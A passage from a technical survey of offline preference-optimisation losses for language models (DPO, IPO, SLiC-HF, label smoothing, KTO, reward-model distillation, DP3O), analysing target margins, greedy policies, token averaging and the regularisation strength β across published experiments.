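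In a finite dataset, a chain of comparisons must likewise link every response to every other, or there are too few equations to determine the policy. Azar and colleagues give an example with three equally likely responses, where the data contain only the first two. The loss fixes only the ratio of those two probabilities, so the third response can have any probability short of 1. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) argues that IPO's KL regularisation also fails because real datasets almost never supply enough constraints.

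The choice of pairs matters even when the chain is complete. Suppose a dataset ranks eleven responses but compares each one only with the next. All ten margins can then equal 1/(2β), so the margin between the best and worst responses is 5/β. At β = 1, this multiplies the reference policy's odds of the best response over the worst by 148, far above the limit of 2.7 that the original objective implies. That limit holds when both responses in each pair are independent draws from μ. A developer who selects pairs in some other way optimises a different objective.

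Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, draw both responses from the current policy instead of a fixed dataset, so any response the policy might produce can be compared. The solution satisfies π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp( p(y ≻ π)/β ), where p(y ≻ π) is the probability that y is preferred to a response drawn from the policy itself. They show that this solution is the Nash equilibrium of a two-player game, meaning that neither player can improve its KL-penalised score by switching policy. The online loss has the same expected gradient as self-play in this game.

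### The three-response experiments

Azar and colleagues compared DPO and IPO on problems with no prompt and three possible responses, a, b and c. The policy was a softmax over three logits. They trained it for 18,000 steps with Adam at a learning rate of 0.01, drawing batches of nine comparisons with replacement. They repeated each run with ten random seeds.

The experiment under the heading "IPO Avoids Greedy Policies" used a dataset in which a beats b, b beats c and a beats c. DPO converged to a policy that always chooses a at every β tested, while IPO avoided that policy when β was large. Training was long enough for DPO to approach its limit. Each logit could move by roughly 180 in 18,000 steps, and a logit difference of 4.6 is enough to make one of two initially equally likely responses 99% likely.

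IPO's three targets for this dataset conflict, because margins of 1/(2β) between a and b and between b and c would put a and c 1/β apart, twice their target. With a uniform reference, the exact IPO solution is the best compromise, which gives a, b and c probabilities proportional to exp(2/(3β)), exp(1/(3β)) and 1.

| β | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
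| 0.1 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.001 |

At β = 0.1, IPO's optimum puts 96% of the probability on one response, which is a greedy policy by most standards. Developers can adjust this concentration through β, so whether IPO produces a greedy policy depends on the value they choose.

If the three comparisons form a cycle instead, with c beating a, every response has the same win rate. The optimum is then the reference policy for both IPO and DPO, so this dataset does not distinguish the methods. Azar and colleagues mention it but focus on the ordered dataset.

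In their next experiment, one response never wins. They report that DPO drives its probability to zero at every β, while IPO lowers it gradually as β falls. They consider such a response more common in real data than one that beats all the others, because a small dataset will include many responses only once. With one comparison per prompt, every rejected response has one loss and no wins.

The dataset as printed cannot produce that result. It contains two comparisons, a over b and b over a, and the preprint prints the same two. Response c appears in neither, so its logit has no gradient under either loss. The two labels also cancel, so the optimal margin between a and b is zero. Both methods should stay at the reference if they start there, apart from small fluctuations between batches.

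The likely explanation is that the paper's description of the dataset leaves out a comparison. If the dataset also contains a comparison that c loses, to either a or b, DPO's optimum gives c zero probability and a and b half each. IPO's optimum gives c a probability of 1/(1 + 2e^(1/(2β))), which is 0.32 at β = 10, 0.23 at β = 1 and 0.003 at β = 0.1. This matches the reported behaviour. The experiment would then support a claim about responses that have lost a comparison, but not about the paper's "unobserved" response.

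### The four-response experiment

The conference version adds an experiment with four responses, a uniform reference and the following probabilities that the row response beats the column response.

| | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ | y₄ | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.99 |
| y₂ | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.51 |
| y₃ | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.75 |
| y₄ | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 2.75 |

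The first three responses form a cycle, so no set of Bradley-Terry rewards fits the table. Azar and colleagues report that at β = 0.1, IPO picks y₄, which beats each of the others 75% of the time, while DPO picks y₁ because it beats y₂ 99% of the time. They also report that a larger β keeps IPO, but not DPO, near the uniform reference.

Neither statement about DPO holds for its exact optimum if all pairs are equally common. Write r(y) for DPO's implicit reward. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives, for every response y,

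Σ p(y ≻ y′) = Σ σ( r(y) − r(y′) ), with both sums over all four responses y′.

The left side is the row total. The right side increases with r(y) and is the same function for every response, so a larger row total means a larger implicit reward. DPO therefore ranks y₄ first, then y₁, y₃ and y₂. IPO produces the same order because its win rates are the row totals divided by four. The argument also holds for an unequal data distribution if both responses are drawn from it independently. The two losses then rank responses in the same order by how much probability they gain relative to the reference, and differ only in the size of the gains.

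| β | Probability of y₄, IPO | Probability of y₄, DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.78 | above 0.999 |

As β falls, DPO's policy concentrates much faster than IPO's, but at β = 10 it stays almost as close to the reference as IPO's does. No preference in the table is unanimous, so DPO's optimum is finite and β regularises the policy.

Azar and colleagues' explanation for y₁ fits the general objective with log-odds better than it fits the DPO loss. The two can have different optima when the Bradley-Terry model fails. But even the log-odds objective ranks y₄ first here, with summed log-odds of 3.30 against 2.40 for y₁. It would rank y₁ above y₄ only if y₁ beat y₂ more than about 99.6% of the time. A small sample with different numbers of comparisons for different pairs could produce the reported result, because sampled labels can be unanimous when the true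 preferences are not. If so, the experiment is another example of the danger of scarce labels and adds no evidence about complex preferences.

### Summing or averaging over tokens

All of these experiments treat a response as a single choice, but a language model generates it token by token. The derivation uses the probability of the whole response, so the log-ratios in the margin should be sums over tokens. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025), which compares such losses, writes IPO this way. But Grinsztajn, Flet-Berliac and colleagues, including Azar, point out in *Averaging log-likelihoods in direct alignment* (2024) that the IPO paper never discusses whether to sum or average, and that Hugging Face's widely used implementation averages.

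With averaging, the target of 1/(2β) applies to the difference between the two responses' per-token averages. If both responses have 50 tokens and β = 0.1, the summed loss has a target margin of 5 in total, whereas the averaged loss has a target of 5 per token, or 250 in total. A developer who averages would need β = 5 to match the summed loss at β = 0.1.

When the two responses differ in length, no single factor converts the averaged target into a total margin. Suppose the chosen response has 100 tokens, the rejected one has 50 and β = 0.3, which makes the averaged target 1.67. Training can bring the averaged loss to zero by only raising the chosen response's log-probability, which gives a total margin of 167, or by only lowering the rejected response's, which gives 83.

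Summing also has a drawback: at a fixed β, the summed loss allows much larger changes to individual token probabilities in short answers than in long ones. A total margin of 5 requires an average shift of 1 per token between two five-token answers, but only 0.01 per token between two 500-token answers.

Grinsztajn and colleagues show that the averaged loss also follows from a regularised objective, though a different one. They raise each response's reference probability to the power 1/|y|, where |y| is its number of tokens, and renormalise. They then apply the usual exponential of the reward and undo the first step. Apart from a factor that depends only on length, the optimal policy multiplies the reference probability by exp(|y| · r/β) instead of exp(r/β). For IPO with responses of equal length n, the limit on how far the odds can move rises from e^(1/β) to e^(n/β). This limit is still finite,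 but it hardly restricts the policy for an ordinary paragraph of text unless β is large.

Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* documentation equates β with the IPO paper's τ and lists a default of 0.1 for every loss. Its IPO entry does not mention averaging log-probabilities over tokens. A developer who relies on the paper's formula could therefore expect far stronger regularisation than code that uses this averaging provides.

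Grinsztajn and colleagues also compared the two conventions. They trained Llama 2 7B for two epochs to summarise Reddit posts and scored the results with a reward model fitted to the same preference dataset. The best β was 0.01 with sums and 0.3 with averages for IPO, and 0.1 and 3 for DPO. These figures, from the appendix, differ by a factor of thirty, although the main text gives a factor of ten. Thirty is closer to the ratio expected from the lengths of the generated summaries, which were roughly 35 to 70 tokens. The values of β tested were about a factor of three apart, so the measured ratio is approximate.

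At β = 0.01, summed IPO has a target margin of 50. This setting scored best, and at its optimum the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one are e⁵⁰ times the odds under the reference policy. A policy that reached this finite target would be practically deterministic between the two responses. A trained policy may stop well short of it, and the reward scores do not measure how varied the outputs remained.

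With averaging, the reward rose more slowly at first than with summing, then was higher for a while, and finally levelled off at a similar value. In the first epoch and a half, averaged losses also reached higher rewards at a given summary length. Later in training, every method began to exploit the reward model, and some summaries ended in endless punctuation. This was more pronounced with averaging, for both IPO and DPO.

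## Other losses that aim at a finite margin

The DPO and IPO losses both depend on a stored comparison only through βρ, the regularisation strength times the margin. DPO applies a logistic loss to βρ, and IPO in effect applies a squared loss. In *Generalized Preference Optimization*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) study a family of losses f(βρ), where f is convex and decreasing at zero, so training begins by widening the margin.

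The family comes from reward modelling. A reward model that predicts which of two responses won is a binary classifier whose score is the difference in rewards, and statisticians have devised many losses for such classifiers. Tang and colleagues turn each of these into a loss for the policy by replacing the reward difference with βρ. They prove that, as with DPO, the policy that minimises f(βρ) is also the RLHF optimum for a reward function that minimises the same f.

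### The tail of the loss

The table below lists the six losses they consider, where v = βρ. The last three columns give the slope of f when the margin is strongly negative, at the start of training, and when the margin is large and positive.

| Loss | f(v) | Slope at v = −5 | Slope at v = 0 | Slope at v = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | log(1 + e⁻ᵛ) | −0.99 | −0.5 | −0.007 |
| Exponential | e⁻ᵛ | −148 | −1 | −0.007 |
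| Savage | 1/(1 + eᵛ)² | −0.013 | −0.25 | −0.00009 |
| Hinge (SLiC) | max(0, 1 − v) | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Truncated quadratic | max(0, 1 − v)² | −12 | −2 | 0 |
| Squared (IPO) | (v − 1)² | −12 | −2 | +8 |

Where a loss slopes downwards, a gradient step widens the margin. The logistic, exponential and Savage losses slope downwards everywhere, so on a unanimous pair they keep widening the margin, though ever more slowly. The hinge and truncated quadratic losses are flat from v = 1 onwards, so training on that pair stops there. The squared loss slopes upwards beyond v = 1, so training narrows any margin that overshoots.

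Tang and colleagues repeated the experiment of Azar and colleagues with three responses, in which a beats b, b beats c and a beats c. At β = 1, the logistic, exponential and Savage losses all converged to a policy that always chooses a. The other three losses kept the probability of a closer to its value under the uniform reference. The two groups differ in whether the slope of the loss reaches zero at a finite margin. How fast the slope shrinks affects only how long the policy takes to become greedy. Tang and colleagues instead attribute the greedy policies to tails that do not vanish fast enough, but the Savage loss flattens much faster than the logistic loss and still produces a greedy policy.

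The outcomes for this dataset can be calculated exactly. At β = 1, gradient descent on the hinge or truncated quadratic loss stops with probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 for a, b and c, and the squared loss gives 0.56, 0.29 and 0.15. At β = 0.1, all three losses put more than 99.8% of the probability on a. As with IPO, a finite target prevents a greedy policy only if β is large enough.

The squared loss in this family has a target of 1/β, whereas IPO's target is 1/(2β). A result that Tang and colleagues report for the squared loss at β = 1 therefore corresponds to IPO at β = 0.5. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) writes IPO as (βρ − 1/2)², which has IPO's original target of 1/(2β).

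A loss that is flat above its target margin gives a weaker guarantee against greedy policies than one that penalises margins above the target. The hinge loss is zero for every margin above 1/β, so a greedy policy minimises it on a unanimous pair just as well as a moderate one does. Training ends at the moderate policy only because it starts from the reference policy. If training on other pairs widens the margin further through shared parameters, the hinge loss has no gradient to reduce it.

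The losses also treat divided opinion differently. The next table gives the value of βρ at the optimum for a pair with many labels.

| Loss | 60% prefer the first response | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, Savage | 0.41 | 1.39 | infinite |
| Exponential | 0.20 | 0.69 | infinite |
| Hinge | 1 | 1 | 1 or more |
| Truncated quadratic | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 or more |
| Squared | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 |

The hinge loss has the same optimum for a 60% majority as for an 80% one, so it exaggerates narrow majorities and discards information about preference strength.

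The left tail matters when labels are wrong. If the policy strongly contradicts a label, the exponential loss produces a very large gradient and the Savage loss almost none. The Savage loss therefore limits the damage from mislabelled pairs, but it is slow to correct the policy when the label is right. It is convex only for v above about −0.69, although Tang and colleagues list it among the convex losses.

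Changing f requires no new data or models, but β needs retuning. Near the reference policy, any smooth f behaves like a squared loss whose β is multiplied by |f″(0)/f′(0)|. This factor is ½ for the logistic loss, so DPO needs about twice the β to regularise as strongly at the start. The factor is 1 for the exponential loss, which suggests it should need the same β as the squared loss. In a summarisation test, however, the squared and truncated quadratic losses scored best at a β of about 1, while most of the others, including the exponential, scored best at about 10. The tails of the loss evidently matter more for choosing β than its curvature at the start.

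### The original hinge loss

SLiC-HF (2023), short for sequence likelihood calibration with human feedback, introduced the hinge loss to preference training. The original method differs from the version that Tang and colleagues analyse. According to *RePO* (2025), a paper on a related loss, SLiC-HF compares the log-probabilities of the two responses, requires a gap of at least γ between them, and adds a regularisation term. The gap is calculated without the reference probabilities.

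This makes a large difference when the reference strongly favours the rejected response. Suppose the reference gives the rejected response a log-probability 20 higher than the chosen one. The original hinge stays active until the policy favours the chosen response by γ, which requires ρ to reach 20 + γ. The hinge on βρ stops once ρ reaches 1/β, and at β = 1 the rejected response is then still much more likely than the chosen one. SLiC-HF therefore corrects the ranking, which IPO may not do, but it doesn't limit how far the odds can move from the reference.

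Staying close to the starting model then depends on the added term. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) shows that the hinge contributes a gradient of constant size until the gap reaches its target and none after that, while a supervised term with a fixed weight remains active throughout. Tang and colleagues leave the supervised term out of their analysis, so their results are weak evidence about SLiC-HF as its developers designed it.

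### Changing the labels

Developers can also keep the logistic loss and change the labels. Label smoothing treats each recorded judgement as if it had a small probability ε of being wrong:

L = −(1 − ε) · log σ(βρ) − ε · log σ(−βρ).

This loss is lowest where σ(βρ) = 1 − ε, so the target margin is

ρ = (1/β) · log( (1 − ε)/ε ).

With label smoothing, a pair with a single label behaves like one on which a share 1 − ε of many annotators agreed. The target margin is finite for any ε above zero, but it can still be very large. At ε = 0.1 and β = 0.1, it is 22 nats (units of natural logarithm), which multiplies the reference odds by about 3.5 billion. IPO's target at the same β is 5 nats, which multiplies them by 148. Matching that target with label smoothing without changing β would require an ε of 0.38, which amounts to assuming that more than a third of the labels are wrong.

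Smoothing also distorts preferences that the data measure well. If many annotators have judged a pair and 80% prefer one response, smoothing with ε = 0.1 lowers the effective share to 74%. At β = 0.1, the margin falls from 13.9 to 10.5.

Noise-corrected DPO has a different aim. It assumes that a known share ε of labels has been reversed at random, and it reweights the loss to cancel the effect:

L = [ −(1 − ε) · log σ(βρ) + ε · log σ(−βρ) ] / (1 − 2ε).

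If 80% of annotators prefer a response and 10% of labels are then reversed at random, the dataset shows a preference of 74%. Over a large dataset, the correction restores the optimum for 80%. On a pair with one label, however, this loss has no minimum. At ε = 0.1, its slope with respect to βρ approaches −0.125 as βρ grows, so training continues to widen the margin at a steady rate long after DPO's gradient has almost vanished. The correction therefore strengthens the push towards the greedy solution on individual pairs.

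KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, 2024) needs only a label of good or bad for each response, rather than preference pairs. For a good response, it maximises the sigmoid of β · (log(π/π_ref) − z), where z is an estimate of the policy's KL divergence from the reference. For a bad response, it reverses the sign inside the sigmoid. The sigmoid saturates at both ends, so responses with very high or very low log-ratios barely affect training. Like the Savage loss, KTO is therefore less sensitive to labels that the policy strongly contradicts. However, saturation does not create a finite target, because with z fixed, raising the probability of a good response always lowers the loss.

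### Distilling a reward model

With a fixed ε, label smoothing shares IPO's drawback of a single target for every pair with one label. Fisch and colleagues instead take the target for each pair from a reward model. Their loss is

L = ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) − βρ(y₁, y₂) )²,

where ρ(y₁, y₂) is the margin of y₁ over y₂. Training moves the margin towards the reward gap divided by β. At β = 1, a gap of 0.1 gives a target of 0.1 and a gap of 3 gives a target of 3. They call this distillation, the usual word for training one model to reproduce another's outputs.

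Fisch and colleagues prove that the minimiser of this loss is exactly the RLHF optimum for the reward r, for any β above zero. The proof requires finite rewards, a reference policy that gives every response positive probability, and training pairs that cover every possible response, but it does not require the Bradley-Terry model. They present IPO as the special case in which the winner of each pair has a reward of 1 and the loser has a reward of 0.

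Unlike DPO, distillation requires developers to train a reward model and score the responses with it. They can do the scoring once, in advance and in parallel, and the policy still generates no text during training. The reward model may be larger than the policy. The distillation pairs need no human labels, so developers can add as many as they like.

As in RLHF, the targets stay moderate only if the reward model does not fit unanimous labels too closely. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, offer some evidence that reward models are less prone to this than policies. They trained a policy and a reward model, both built on the same network, on randomly reversed labels. The policy memorised the labels completely, while the reward model's accuracy stayed at chance. They attribute the difference to the output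 layer. The reward model reduces each response to a single number, whereas the policy's implicit reward sums log-ratios over every token, which gives it far more ways to fit a label. The result comes from one setting, and a reward model with more training or capacity could well memorise labels too.

### A family of reward models

A single reward model may be wrong in a systematic way. Fisch and colleagues therefore propose a pessimistic objective over a set S of plausible reward models. The policy should maximise the lowest value that any r in S gives to

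E_π[ r(x, y) ] − E_ref[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref ),

where the first two terms are the average rewards of responses drawn from the policy and from the reference. Subtracting the reference's reward means that only improvement counts, and it removes any constant difference between reward models. The choice of S involves a trade-off. A small set may contain no good reward model, while a very large one will include some model that penalises any change, which keeps the policy at the reference.

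For a single reward r, the maximum of this objective is β · KL(π_ref ‖ π_r), where π_r is the RLHF optimum for r. Fisch and colleagues conclude that the pessimistic solution is the π_r with the smallest KL(π_ref ‖ π_r) among the rewards in S. Their proof swaps the order of the maximum and the minimum, which is valid if S contains all weighted averages of its members but can fail if S is a finite list. Suppose one reward model scores a above b, another scores b above a by the same margin, and the reference gives both equal probability. The pessimistic optimum is then the reference, which is not optimal for either reward model.

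In practice, they minimise

min over r in S of L(r) + γ · KL( π_ref ‖ π ),

where L(r) is the distillation loss for r. They choose the best-fitting reward model separately for each batch. The KL divergence here averages over the reference's responses, whereas the penalty in RLHF averages over the policy's. It becomes infinite if the policy gives zero probability to anything the reference might produce, so it directly opposes a greedy policy, with a strength that γ controls.

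They also add this term to the ordinary DPO loss and call the result pessimistic DPO. To analyse it, they estimate the KL term from the stored responses alone and hold the probability of the chosen response fixed. The optimal margin is then finite and equals that of label smoothing with ε = γ/β. At β = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, the largest γ in their main experiments, the margin is again 22 nats.

### Tests on biased preferences

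Fisch and colleagues tested these methods on data with a misleading link between length and preference. They trained an "oracle" reward model on human judgements of Reddit summaries and used it to relabel every pair, so that they knew the true reward. After relabelling, the longer summary won in 61% of the pairs where one was at least 10% longer. They then selected training sets of 30,000 pairs, varying the share won by the longer summary from 20% to 80% across sets.

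All the policies started from the same small PaLM 2 model and trained for 10,000 steps with 16 pairs per batch, or about five passes through the data. Fisch and colleagues tuned DPO over seven values of β from 0.01 to 100, and IPO over values from 0.01 to 25. The pessimistic ensemble had five reward models, trained on subsets in which the longer summary won 20%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 80% of the time.

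When the longer summary was preferred in at most half of the pairs, all the distillation methods got a higher oracle reward than DPO and IPO (p < 0.01), and the ensemble generally did best. These cases are harder because the training data favour short summaries more than the oracle does. When the longer summary was preferred in more than 60% of pairs, distillation from a single reward model did best and again beat DPO and IPO (p < 0.01). Pessimistic DPO, which uses no reward model, had no advantage over the distillation methods, so the improvement seems to come mainly from the reward model.

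Fisch and colleagues knew that length was the source of bias and built the ensemble to vary in that respect. The ensemble benefited from this knowledge, which developers often lack. The reward model that best matched the policy often had the opposite bias from the training data. An ensemble of checkpoints from a single reward model's training run brought no improvement.

Without an artificial bias, the gains over DPO were small. On a dataset of human judgements about helpfulness, with Gemini 1.0 Ultra as judge, the ensemble policy beat the SFT model in 65.8% of comparisons, the single-model distillation policy in 65.6% and DPO in 64.2%. In direct comparisons with DPO, the ensemble won 49.7% and lost 46.9%, while single-model distillation won 48.2% and lost 48.2%. The two experiments support distillation as a defence against biased preferences, but they don't show that it prevents greedy policies,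 because neither measured how concentrated the policies were.

### An objection to IPO's fixed target

Fisch and colleagues also argue that IPO handles transitive preferences badly. If the data show only that a beats b and b beats c, IPO puts the scores of a and c 1/β apart. If an annotator confirms that a beats c, the three targets conflict, as in the three-response experiment, and the gap shrinks to 2/(3β) even though the new evidence favours a. In numerical tests, pessimistic DPO gave almost the same solution with and without the extra comparison.

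The effect grows with the length of the chain. In the earlier example of eleven responses, adding all the missing comparisons reduces the gap between the best and worst responses from 5/β to 0.91/β.

A good defence of IPO is that the smaller gap is the one its objective specifies. When every pair is equally represented, the best response has a win rate of 10.5/11 and the worst 0.5/11, and dividing their difference by β gives that gap, 0.91/β. The objection still applies for anyone who wants a margin to measure confidence that one response is better, because a win rate does not measure that. The hinge and truncated quadratic losses avoid the problem because a and c are already further apart than the target margin, so the extra comparison has no effect.

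### Distilling preference probabilities

Zhang and colleagues distil probabilities instead of rewards. Their method, DP3O (distilled preference probability policy optimisation), first trains an explicit preference model, in practice a Bradley-Terry reward model. Let p̂ be the probability this model gives to the recorded winner. DP3O then trains the policy with the logistic loss, but replaces the label of 1 with

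q = λ + (1 − λ) · p̂,

where λ is a weight between 0 and 1 on the original label. (They write α for λ.) The target margin is (1/β) · log(q/(1 − q)), which is finite if λ and p̂ are both below 1. At λ = 1 the method is ordinary DPO. At λ = 0 it has the same optimum as the distillation loss of Fisch and colleagues, because a policy that matches the preference model's probabilities also matches its reward gaps.

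The method amounts to label smoothing with a separate ε for each pair. If the preference model gives the winner a probability of 0.8 and λ is 0.5, then q is 0.9 and the target at β = 0.1 is the familiar 22 nats. If the model gives the winner only 0.3, q is 0.65 and the target is 6.2. With λ = 0, the target for this second pair would be −8.5, and the policy would learn to prefer the response the annotator rejected. As with IPO, the gradient narrows a margin that exceeds its target. This correction is at most β · (1 − q), whereas IPO's grows with the overshoot.

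Zhang and colleagues compared the methods by training Pythia 2.8B on single-turn dialogues at β = 0.05. They set ε to 0.3 for label smoothing and noise-corrected DPO. A 7-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels and was also used to evaluate the results. Iterative DPO is the only method in the table that generates new responses. It ran for three rounds and used a preference model to label those responses. The win rates below are averages over comparisons with the base model and with the chosen responses in the dataset.

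| Method | No added noise | 30% of labels reversed | 45% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.3 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Label smoothing | 54.7 | 42.3 | 37.5 |
| Noise-corrected DPO | 58.3 | 55.0 | 37.1 |
| Reward-model distillation | 64.6 | 55.3 | 37.8 |
| DP3O | 68.0 | 59.6 | 39.9 |
| Iterative DPO | 72.7 | 54.4 | 11.3 |

Label smoothing did worse than plain DPO even with noisy labels, for which it seems well suited. Slow training may be part of the reason. With ε = 0.3, its initial gradient is only 40% of DPO's, and the run lasted only about 73 updates (one pass over 4,700 prompts in batches of 64). After so few updates, the results probably reflect the early gradients more than the optimal margins. Noise-corrected DPO helped at 30% noise, where its assumed ε was correct, but not at 45%.

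Training DP3O, including its preference model, took 1.55 hours, compared with 0.92 for DPO and 2.67 for iterative DPO. Zhang and colleagues describe its performance as comparable to iterative DPO's, but it was almost five points behind without added noise and ahead when the labels were noisy. An implicit preference model gave worse results as the teacher than an explicit one, which suggests that soft labels alone do not explain the gain.

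In their theory, true preference probabilities make the training objective less variable than single labels do, but errors in the preference model add a bias that grows as λ falls. They acknowledge that the benefit depends on the quality of the preference model.

Zhang and colleagues also trained larger models. On the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2, DP3O raised Mistral 7B's length-corrected win rate to 17.6%, compared with 16.6% for reward-model distillation, 15.1% for DPO, 11.8% for IPO and 10.9% for SLiC-HF. With Llama 3 8B, DP3O reached 19.3%, compared with 17.3% for distillation, 18.2% for DPO, 14.4% for IPO and 12.3% for SLiC-HF. The baseline scores came from an earlier paper, so differences in training set-up may account for some of the gaps.

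### Curvature and estimation error

IPO's low scores in that comparison conflict with the conclusion in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, 2025) that the squared loss should do better than the logistic loss. The paper gives an upper bound on the KL divergence between the ideal policy and a trained policy whose loss is slightly above the minimum. This bound becomes looser as the curvature of the loss decreases.

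The squared loss has the same curvature everywhere, whereas the curvature of the logistic loss falls from 0.25 at βρ = 0 to 0.0066 at 5 and 0.00005 at 10. On a unanimous pair, moving from βρ = 5 to βρ = 10 lowers the logistic loss by less than 0.007 but doubles the margin, from 50 to 100 at β = 0.1. We can therefore infer little about the size of the margins from a DPO loss close to its minimum. The truncated quadratic loss is flat beyond its target, so the curvature condition fails there.

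In a small summarisation experiment, Agarwal and colleagues found that the squared loss produced better policies than the logistic loss, and that removing the reference probabilities from the loss caused a small but consistent decline. Tang and colleagues, however, found similar peak performance for all six losses on summarisation once they had tuned β. The shape of the loss may therefore matter less for output quality than the choice of β.

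The theory does not show which loss has the better target, because it measures each policy against the ideal policy for its own loss, and those ideals differ. For the logistic loss under the Bradley-Terry model, the ideal is the RLHF optimum. The squared loss has the corresponding property only if preference probabilities rise linearly with the difference in rewards. Agarwal and colleagues also assume that all log-probabilities are bounded, which excludes DPO's infinite margins.

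Their bound also requires coverage, meaning that the stored responses must be informative about the responses the ideal policy would produce. Changing f cannot supply this information, because each of these losses depends only on margins between stored responses.

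## What a margin between two responses leaves uncontrolled

A finite target stops a loss from driving the margin to infinity. But a margin fixes only how two responses compare, not their total probability. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses and an annotator has compared two of them. At β = 0.5, IPO's target margin is 1/(2β) = 1.

| | Chosen | Rejected | Unseen | IPO loss | KL from reference |
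|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| Moderate policy | 0.439 | 0.161 | 0.400 | 0 | 0.07 |
| Greedy policy | 0.0073 | 0.0027 | 0.990 | 0 | 0.86 |

The moderate and the greedy policy both make the chosen response 2.7 times as likely as the rejected one, so both have zero loss. But 99% of the time, the greedy policy produces a third response that nobody compared with the other two. Its KL divergence from the reference is only 0.86 because this unseen response was common under the reference. If the reference gave that response a probability of 10⁻²⁰, a policy that always produced it would have a KL divergence of 46, and the margin between the other two could still be exactly 1.

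The objective behind IPO rules out this greedy policy, regardless of how annotators would judge the unseen response. At β = 0.5, its optimum can change the odds between two responses by a factor of at most e² ≈ 7.4, but the greedy policy multiplies the odds of the unseen response against the chosen one by about 100. The optimum would give the unseen response a probability of 0.18 if it lost every comparison with the other two, and 0.62 if it won every comparison. The IPO loss allows this probability to take any value between 0 and 1.

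IPO's uniqueness theorem does not apply here, because the reference policy can produce a response that the data distribution μ never produces. Every finite text dataset has such gaps, since a language model gives some probability to every possible string.

*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* makes the same criticism algebraically. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses by the same factor leaves the margin unchanged, because the factor cancels. A factor of 1/60 turns the moderate policy above into the greedy one.

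The paper's remedy, MPO, adds a loss that penalises the policy for assigning low probability to the examples used to train the reference model. In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Mistral 7B on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible sentence endings, and then trained it on unrelated human preferences. HellaSwag accuracy fell from 84.1% to 80.1% with DPO and 81.7% with IPO, but rose to 86.1% with MPO. The rise probably comes from further training on HellaSwag examples, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of regularisation from that of extra training.

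### Which policy training reaches

Many policies have zero loss, but the one gradient descent reaches is not arbitrary. With a separate logit for each response, IPO's gradient raises the chosen response's logit and lowers the rejected response's logit by equal amounts, and does not change the unseen response's logit. Starting from the reference above, training ends at (0.459, 0.169, 0.372), with a KL divergence of 0.07, so the lack of a constraint does no harm in this case.

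When responses share parameters, a finite target for the margin between one pair can still leave other margins too large. In the bag-of-words example of Fisch and colleagues, the chosen and rejected sentences differ only in the words "good" and "bad". IPO widens the gap between the weights of those two words until the margin reaches 1/(2β), so each weight moves by 1/(4β), or 2.5 at β = 0.1. A chosen sentence of twenty words that contains "good" once gains 2.5 nats, while "good" repeated twenty times gains 50. The margin between those two strings is 47.5, although the IPO objective would allow at most 1/β = 10.

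### A penalty on stored pairs and a penalty on samples

Tang and colleagues work out what kind of regularisation these losses do provide. When the policy is still close to the reference, every margin is near zero, and a smooth loss f(βρ) is approximately

E[ f(βρ) ] ≈ f(0) + f′(0) · β · E[ρ] + ½ · f″(0) · β² · E[ρ²],

with averages over the stored pairs. Since f′(0) is negative, the linear term favours wider margins. The squared term penalises any departure of the margin from zero and so pulls the policy back towards the reference. For DPO, the approximation is log 2 − βρ/2 + β²ρ²/8. For the squared loss, it is exact.

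The squared term is the offline counterpart of the KL penalty, but it averages over the data distribution. In the three-response example, it has the same value for the moderate and greedy policies, because ρ = 1 for both.

A comparison of gradients shows when the two penalties agree. With a(y) = log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) as before, the gradient of the KL divergence is

E[ a(y) · ∇log π(y) ], with y drawn from π.

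If pairs come from a fixed distribution, the gradient of the squared penalty ½ρ² is

E[ ( a(y) − a(y′) ) · ( ∇log π(y) − ∇log π(y′) ) ].

Multiplying this out gives two terms like the KL gradient and two cross terms, which combine a(y) with ∇log π(y′) and a(y′) with ∇log π(y). If y and y′ are independent samples from π, the cross terms average to zero because ∇log π averages to zero over samples from π, and the result is proportional to the KL gradient. With samples from any other distribution, the two gradients generally differ.

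An offline dataset can meet this condition only if the starting model generated the responses, and then only at the start of training, because the data stay fixed as the policy changes. At the greedy policy in the table, a gradient step on the KL divergence would lower the probability of the unseen response, but IPO's gradient there is zero.

Tang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a one-dimensional example. The reference is a mixture of three bell curves, the policy is the same mixture shifted by a distance c, and the data come from three narrower bell curves at random positions. The squared penalty and the KL divergence are both zero at c = 0, but the squared penalty also has local minima at values of c far from zero, where gradient descent could stop while the KL divergence remained large. In this example, the policy starts away from the reference and minimises only the penalty.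 Preference training instead starts at the reference, where Tang and colleagues expect the two penalties to move together.

In experiments on a summarisation task with 700-million-parameter models, the squared penalty and the KL divergence rose and fell together during training when β was large. When β was small, the squared penalty grew quickly and became a poor guide to the KL divergence. All the losses tested behaved similarly, though the logistic loss was slightly less stable. In a related test, the choice of loss made little difference to the median KL divergence when β was small. When β was large, the squared and truncated quadratic losses kept the median lowest.

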